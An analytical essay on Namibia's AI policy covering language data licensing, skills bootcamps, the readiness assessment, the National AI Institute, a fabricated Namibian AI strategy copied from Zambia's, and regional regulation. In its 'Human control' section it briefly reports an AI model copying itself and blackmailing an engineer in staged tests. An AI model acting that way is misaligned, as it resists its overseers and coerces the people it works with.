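Kaira reports in *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* that a cabinet committee approved the data protection bill, which then went to the justice ministry for further review, according to the 2026/27 budget papers. In *Doing Business In... 2026*, van Schalkwyk, Strauss and colleagues (2026) still describe it as a draft that would create a supervisory authority and impose duties on organisations that handle personal data. Even a strong data protection law would normally cover information about identifiable people, not a community's shared knowledge of a plant.

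### African Next Voices and the case for open data

African Next Voices shows that Africans can collect a lot of data with consent. Marivate and two colleagues from the project say that speakers give informed consent and receive fair pay. The teams have recorded 17 languages through partners in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and the data they have released is thought to be the largest dataset of African languages for AI. They have not recorded Oshiwambo or Khoekhoegowab. Another speech collection, *WAXAL* (2026), has 5,021 contributors, and the 19 languages in its main set don't include Oshiwambo or Khoekhoegowab either.

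The Gates Foundation provided most of the money for African Next Voices, and Meta provided some. Meta also benefits from the project. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents Meta's speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, lists the project among its partner-created data. This isn't obviously exploitative, since the speakers agreed and Meta released the system as open source, so a Namibian developer can use it too. But the project aims to cover up to twenty of the continent's most widely spoken languages, and Namibia cannot make the funders pay for a language with about a million speakers.

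For such a language, being ignored may be a bigger risk than being exploited, which is a strong argument for open data. If anyone can use an Oshiwambo dataset, foreign companies are more likely to add the language, and a start-up in Windhoek can use the data for free. Küpers plans to let anyone reuse the Oshiwambo test if they credit it and its translators, partly to stop companies from using the work without acknowledgement. In Namibian Sun's *AI could bridge Namibia's digital gap if challenges tackled*, an interviewee named Soni makes a similar case for publishing census data so that AI systems can use it.

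Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, argue that open data mostly helps those who already have computers and money, often outside Africa. Under their licence, researchers and African companies can use a dataset freely, while other companies pay a fee that must fund more data in the same language. They project that a speech dataset could grow from 10 to 893 hours in a year. This seems far too optimistic, because they assume monthly fees that start at 1 per cent of the original cost and rise by 20 per cent each quarter. A year's fees would total about 16 per cent of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price.

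In Namibia, local control has already limited access to language data. According to Rajab and colleagues, Nekoto and colleagues collected more than 5,000 Oshindonga sentences with English translations but could not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the contributors. This left other developers without one of the few existing Oshiwambo datasets.

The better choice probably depends on the data. Namibia loses little by publishing census tables or health leaflets in Oshiwambo, and could gain better AI. For recorded speech, a licence like Rajab and colleagues' may be worth trying even if it raises little money, because contributors keep some say over commercial use. The case for community control is much stronger for medicinal plants, because a community can always publish a remedy later but can't take it back once it's public.

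## Local skills, institutions and rules in place of imported AI

A repository of Namibian data is of little use until somebody builds products from it, and most AI products in Namibia still come from abroad. At the ICT summit in September 2024, Peters complained of over-reliance on imported research and technology, according to a paraphrase in Windhoek Express's *Africa's voice does not echo in AI*. The Brief reported in October 2026 that Namibia's imports of digital services had tripled to N$4.5 billion as people took up AI, which suggests that the reliance is growing. This is only a rough indication, because digital services can include much besides AI, such as film streaming.

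Peters also told the summit that Namibia could "leapfrog", or skip, some stages of technological development. The usual example is the mobile phone, which reached many African villages that had never had a landline. But foreign companies made most of those phones and the equipment on the masts, so the villages leapfrogged by importing. The quickest way for Namibia to get good AI into its clinics is to buy it, but that would deepen the reliance that Peters criticises. Peters hopes to avoid this by training Namibians very quickly.

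### Bootcamps and the market for code

Peters told AfricaLive that universities take years to approve a new programme and that students' skills are obsolete by the time they finish a four-year degree. Peters would instead put unemployed young people through short "bootcamps", where they learn by working on real projects. A group might build an appointment system for a clinic, for instance, and learn about databases when they need one for the clinic's records. The most able would become AI specialists, and new groups would keep starting. Teams of graduates could then sell AI services to foreign clients without leaving Namibia. "AI doesn't require degrees but skills," Peters told The Brief in 2024, adding that 71 per cent of Namibians are under 35.

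Others have had similar ideas. In Nigeria, Google's charitable arm gave 2.8 billion naira to a scheme that trains young and unemployed people in AI, according to the OECD's entry on *AI Talent Development*. In Namibia, a private organisation called AISOD offers accelerated courses, and its founder, Joel Tiago, wants Africans to "design, build and govern" AI themselves, according to the Windhoek Observer's *AISOD sets out vision for Namibia’s AI future*. NUST has also taken a slower route by launching Namibia's first AI degrees, iAfrica reports. Peters and colleagues welcome the degrees in their 2026 chapter as an answer to the shortage of experts. This is a change of emphasis from the AfricaLive interview, but a sensible one, because bootcamps need teachers.

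The plan to export services has held up less well. When Peters described it, in or before May 2024, a beginner could still hope to sell routine programming. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People who can direct AI and judge its work are evidently still worth paying, but DeepMind's engineers have far more experience than a bootcamp graduate. A client in Germany who wants a simple booking page can get it from the same AI that a team in Windhoek would use.

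Peters's objection to degrees also applies to bootcamps. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would roughly triple during a six-month course, so trainees who had learned one programming tool might find it outdated when they graduated. Peters's own field teaches people to find out what a nurse needs and to notice when a system fails her, and those skills should last longer.

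Graduates may also have trouble getting paid by customers abroad. Peters told AfricaLive that Namibian entrepreneurs face a high barrier to foreign markets, often because of rules on international payments, and called this a "lynchpin issue". The teams' best first customers are therefore probably Namibian ministries, clinics and farmers' unions, for whom a developer who speaks Oshiwambo and can visit at short notice is worth more than a cheaper one abroad.

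### The readiness findings and the National AI Institute

The readiness assessment, which NCRST and its partners launched on 11 August 2025, shows that the plan has a long way to go. Only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools (65.4 per cent) had an internet connection in 2023. Mobile 3G signals cover 92.7 per cent, Peters and colleagues write, but many rural areas lack electricity. A school-leaver from one of the 693 unconnected schools would probably need basic computer lessons before a bootcamp could help.

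The assessment also found no regulatory framework for AI and, as the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported, no laws on how the state should buy it. At the launch, NCRST's Simeon Hamukoshi said Namibia was almost ready for AI, according to Gaiseb. NAMPA's *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025) reports that he also said the country had no formal rules for it. Responsibility for AI is divided among NCRST, two ministries and the prime minister's office.

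Computing power is harder to judge. If the two universities' high-performance computing centres were underused in 2024, as Peters said, Namibia was probably shorter of trained people and usable data than of machines. However, a centre built for simulating weather may not have the graphics processors that AI training requires. More capacity may be coming. The government has made a National Data Centre one of its flagship projects for 2026/27, according to The Brief's *Namibia to establish National Data Centre under N$639.2m ICT budget* (2026), and allAfrica reported that NUST was discussing a solar-powered AI research cluster with a German institute in October 2025. According to Peters, Namibia imports up to 70 per cent of its electricity from South Africa, so a data centre in Windhoek without solar power would run partly on imported electricity.

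Peters wanted an AI institute to combine training, development and policy research. It would have a coding academy whose members would also build AI and e-government systems, and a research arm to study AI governance and laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Peters thought the institute could eventually earn money by hiring out its teams. The Fourth Industrial Revolution task force had recommended an institute in 2022. By the time the readiness report recommended much the same, Lameck Amugongo, who led the survey on African values, was impatient. Amugongo (2025), in *AI is more than a readiness assessment report*, called the intentions noble but found little that was new. Amugongo wrote in the same article, which appeared in The Namibian as *Why Namibia’s AI future won’t be found in a report*, that calls for an institute and better digital skills had been on the country's agenda for three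 or four years.

NCRST opened the National AI Institute on 23 September 2026 and organised it around four gaps from the assessment, Whitehead reports. These are probably the four persistent challenges listed in Windhoek Express' *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*: missing regulation, too few experts, weak infrastructure and low public awareness. If so, the institute has a wider job than the academy Peters described, and may have little money to do it. NCRST raised N$91.1 million in 2024/25 for all its work, from biotechnology to renewable energy, with just over half coming from grants, partnerships and sponsors, according to The Brief's *NCRST mobilises N$91m to advance science and innovation* (2025). Namibia's reported imports of digital services are about fifty times that total.

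Peters told AfricaLive that NCRST should count failures as well as successes, as long as people learn from them. This would also be a good way to judge the institute, which would need to publish how many trainees have paid work a year later and how many of its systems have been dropped by clinics or ministries.

### Building a model or adapting one

With a budget of this size, Namibia can't train a general chatbot that competes with the leading ones. It can build small models for particular jobs, such as warning farmers about livestock disease. For tasks that need fluent language, it can adapt an open model, which anyone can download and change. The institute could train such a model further on Oshiwambo text, test it with nurses in Ohangwena and run it on a university's computers. Patients' questions would then stay in the country, and the clinics could keep using the model if its maker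 stopped supporting it.

This would not satisfy Peters completely. If developers embed their culture unknowingly, a downloaded model contains its makers' norms, and further training may remove only those the institute notices. Still, Namibians could change this model themselves, which they cannot do with a foreign company's closed chatbot.

Namibia could share the cost of this work with its neighbours. Oshikwanyama, for example, is also spoken in Angola, so the two countries could pay for one dataset. NCRST already works with Botswana, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia in a network that supports start-ups. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 encourages developing countries to build datasets and affordable computing together, but Tombe and Kilungu (2026) report in *Priorities for Africa* that the UN has created no mechanism for doing so. They also report that Google funds a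 hub for more than 40 African languages. If governments leave the pooling to Google, Google will probably choose the languages.

### The AI strategy that did not exist

As an example of unchecked reliance on AI, Peters describes a Namibian AI strategy that an AI system invented and somebody wrote into a politician's speech. A very similar story had appeared in February 2025, six months before Peters told hers, when IT News Africa's *Nambia Launches National AI Strategy* (2025) announced a plan with a national AI council, working groups for each sector, and projects in health, education, agriculture and mining. The article misspells the country's name throughout and refers once to "Zambia's AI ecosystem". The OECD's summary of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) shows that Zambia's strategy has the same kind of council and working groups and covers all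 four sectors. Somebody, or some program, seems to have attributed Zambia's strategy to Namibia.

The mistake became harder to spot as it spread. The Habari Network's *Namibia’s National AI Strategy* (2025) repeated the news on 21 February, but spelled the country's name correctly and left out the mention of Zambia, which had been the best clue to the mistake. *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*, a long analysis by CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, then praised Namibia's "bold bet on decentralisation" and contrasted it with Rwanda's approach. It noted that nobody had published the strategy, yet all nine footnotes about the strategy's contents lead to the IT News Africa article. CIPIT later rewrote the post around the readiness report and added a note about "additional research and contextual updates", but the note does not mention the error.

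This is probably the episode Peters meant, although Peters said the links the AI cited led nowhere, and the IT News Africa article can still be read. An AI system may have made the original mistake or only repeated a journalist's.

Either way, the story supports Peters's warning about trust better than their argument for local AI. Foreign norms had nothing to do with the error, and a law centre in Nairobi passed it on, though one call to NCRST would have settled the matter. A model trained in Windhoek could have made the same error, because a program scraping everything about Namibia would have collected these articles too.

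In a similar case, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it barely two weeks later, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). UNN's *South Africa withdrew its AI policy* reports that journal editors had confirmed that articles cited in the draft did not exist. The communications minister said the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight" of AI was crucial.

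Namibia's real AI strategy is still in preparation. The February 2026 chapter says the country has none, and none seems to have followed by early December. ITWeb's *Namibia taps Deloitte for AI* reports that the government has engaged the multinational firm Deloitte to help. It also quotes the information minister, Emma Theofelus, as saying that consultations had begun under NCRST and that the government wanted a strategy before it introduced legislation. Yet in September 2025 an official in her ministry said it had already drafted an AI bill, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2025). The institute has therefore opened before the strategy meant to guide it, and the drafters may have to revise the bill once the strategy is ready.

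### African rules for imported products

The delay matters because Peters fears that "high risk AI" may enter Africa while Namibia lacks the research to advise its government. Suppose a lender in Windhoek buys a foreign program that scores loan applicants. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk and sets requirements for the data, the records and human oversight. Namibia has no AI law that requires the lender to check whether the program works for people who are paid in cash or share a phone. Peters gives no example of a company selling a product in Africa because Europe would not accept it, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

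Rules for government purchases might be the easiest place to start. Before a ministry bought a diagnostic system, the seller would have to show how it performed on Namibian patients, and the ministry could refuse to buy it if it did badly. The results would also provide the evidence about foreign products that the readiness assessment lacks.

Namibia already has principles to draw on. The Windhoek Statement, which came out of a 2022 forum that Namibia hosted with UNESCO, calls for data governance that reflects local values, data protection laws and better connections, according to CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted that year, urges member states to act. UNESCO gave technical support for that strategy too, so even the African rules owe a good deal to an organisation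 based in Paris. That is no reason to reject them, but Namibians still have to decide how to apply them to a lender in Windhoek.

Peters also warned in 2024 that laws would develop unequally, and so far they have. DLA Piper notes that Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia are among the few African countries with national AI policies, and UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* reports that Zimbabwe has launched a strategy for those years. A company can sell a poorly tested product wherever nobody checks. Namibia has only about three million people, so a company that disliked its rules could stay away. It would be harder to ignore the same requirements across southern Africa. Namibia's information ministry already draws on the region's model laws for data protection and cybercrime, so a shared model law on AI seems a realistic next step.

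African countries have gained some say at the UN. Its new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, eight of them African, and its first global dialogue on AI governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Obiudo (2026), in *Who is Training the Workforce on AI Competency?*, called the dialogue "a genuine shift". Tombe and Kilungu think such forums are valuable but not enough, because people suffer AI's harms in particular places and need a national authority that can act. They also show why that authority should be independent of the government. During Kenya's 2024 tax protests, networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated pictures, some showing protesters with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. Peters gives the state a large role but says little about governments misusing AI, which is a gap in the argument.

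### Human control

Peters wants people to stay in charge of AI, whoever builds it, and told van der Walt that AI must remain a tool and that "critical decisions must be taken by a human". Peters does not want people to avoid AI, since nearly every platform includes it and boycotting it would mean withdrawing from society. To illustrate the danger, Peters said that a Claude model in business use had copied itself and blackmailed an engineer, but Anthropic's report describes such behaviour in staged tests with fictional people.

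Peters also said that if you try to make AI autonomous, "it will not work". As a prediction about what AI can do, this looks wrong for much software work. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models can succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. A program can check the answers to these tasks, and a hospital could not accept a system that failed half the time. But models are improving fast enough that nobody should base a policy on AI remaining incapable of working autonomously.

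Peters's view that people should make critical decisions doesn't depend on that prediction. Peters supports this view partly by arguing that AI lacks instinct, so a machine told to kill in a war would not spare children as a person would. But people in wars do kill children, and a later system might be better at recognising them. Accountability is a stronger reason. A court can question and punish a commander, or a doctor who refused treatment, and this remains true even if a machine makes fewer mistakes.

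Human oversight is useful only if the person in charge can disagree with the machine. A clerk who must review 200 AI-scored loan applications a day will approve nearly all of them, and the lender can still say that a human decided. Namibia's rules would need to give the clerk enough time, the reasons for each score and the authority to overrule it. Having a human author did not keep the invented strategy out of the politician's speech, although the author could have checked the links.
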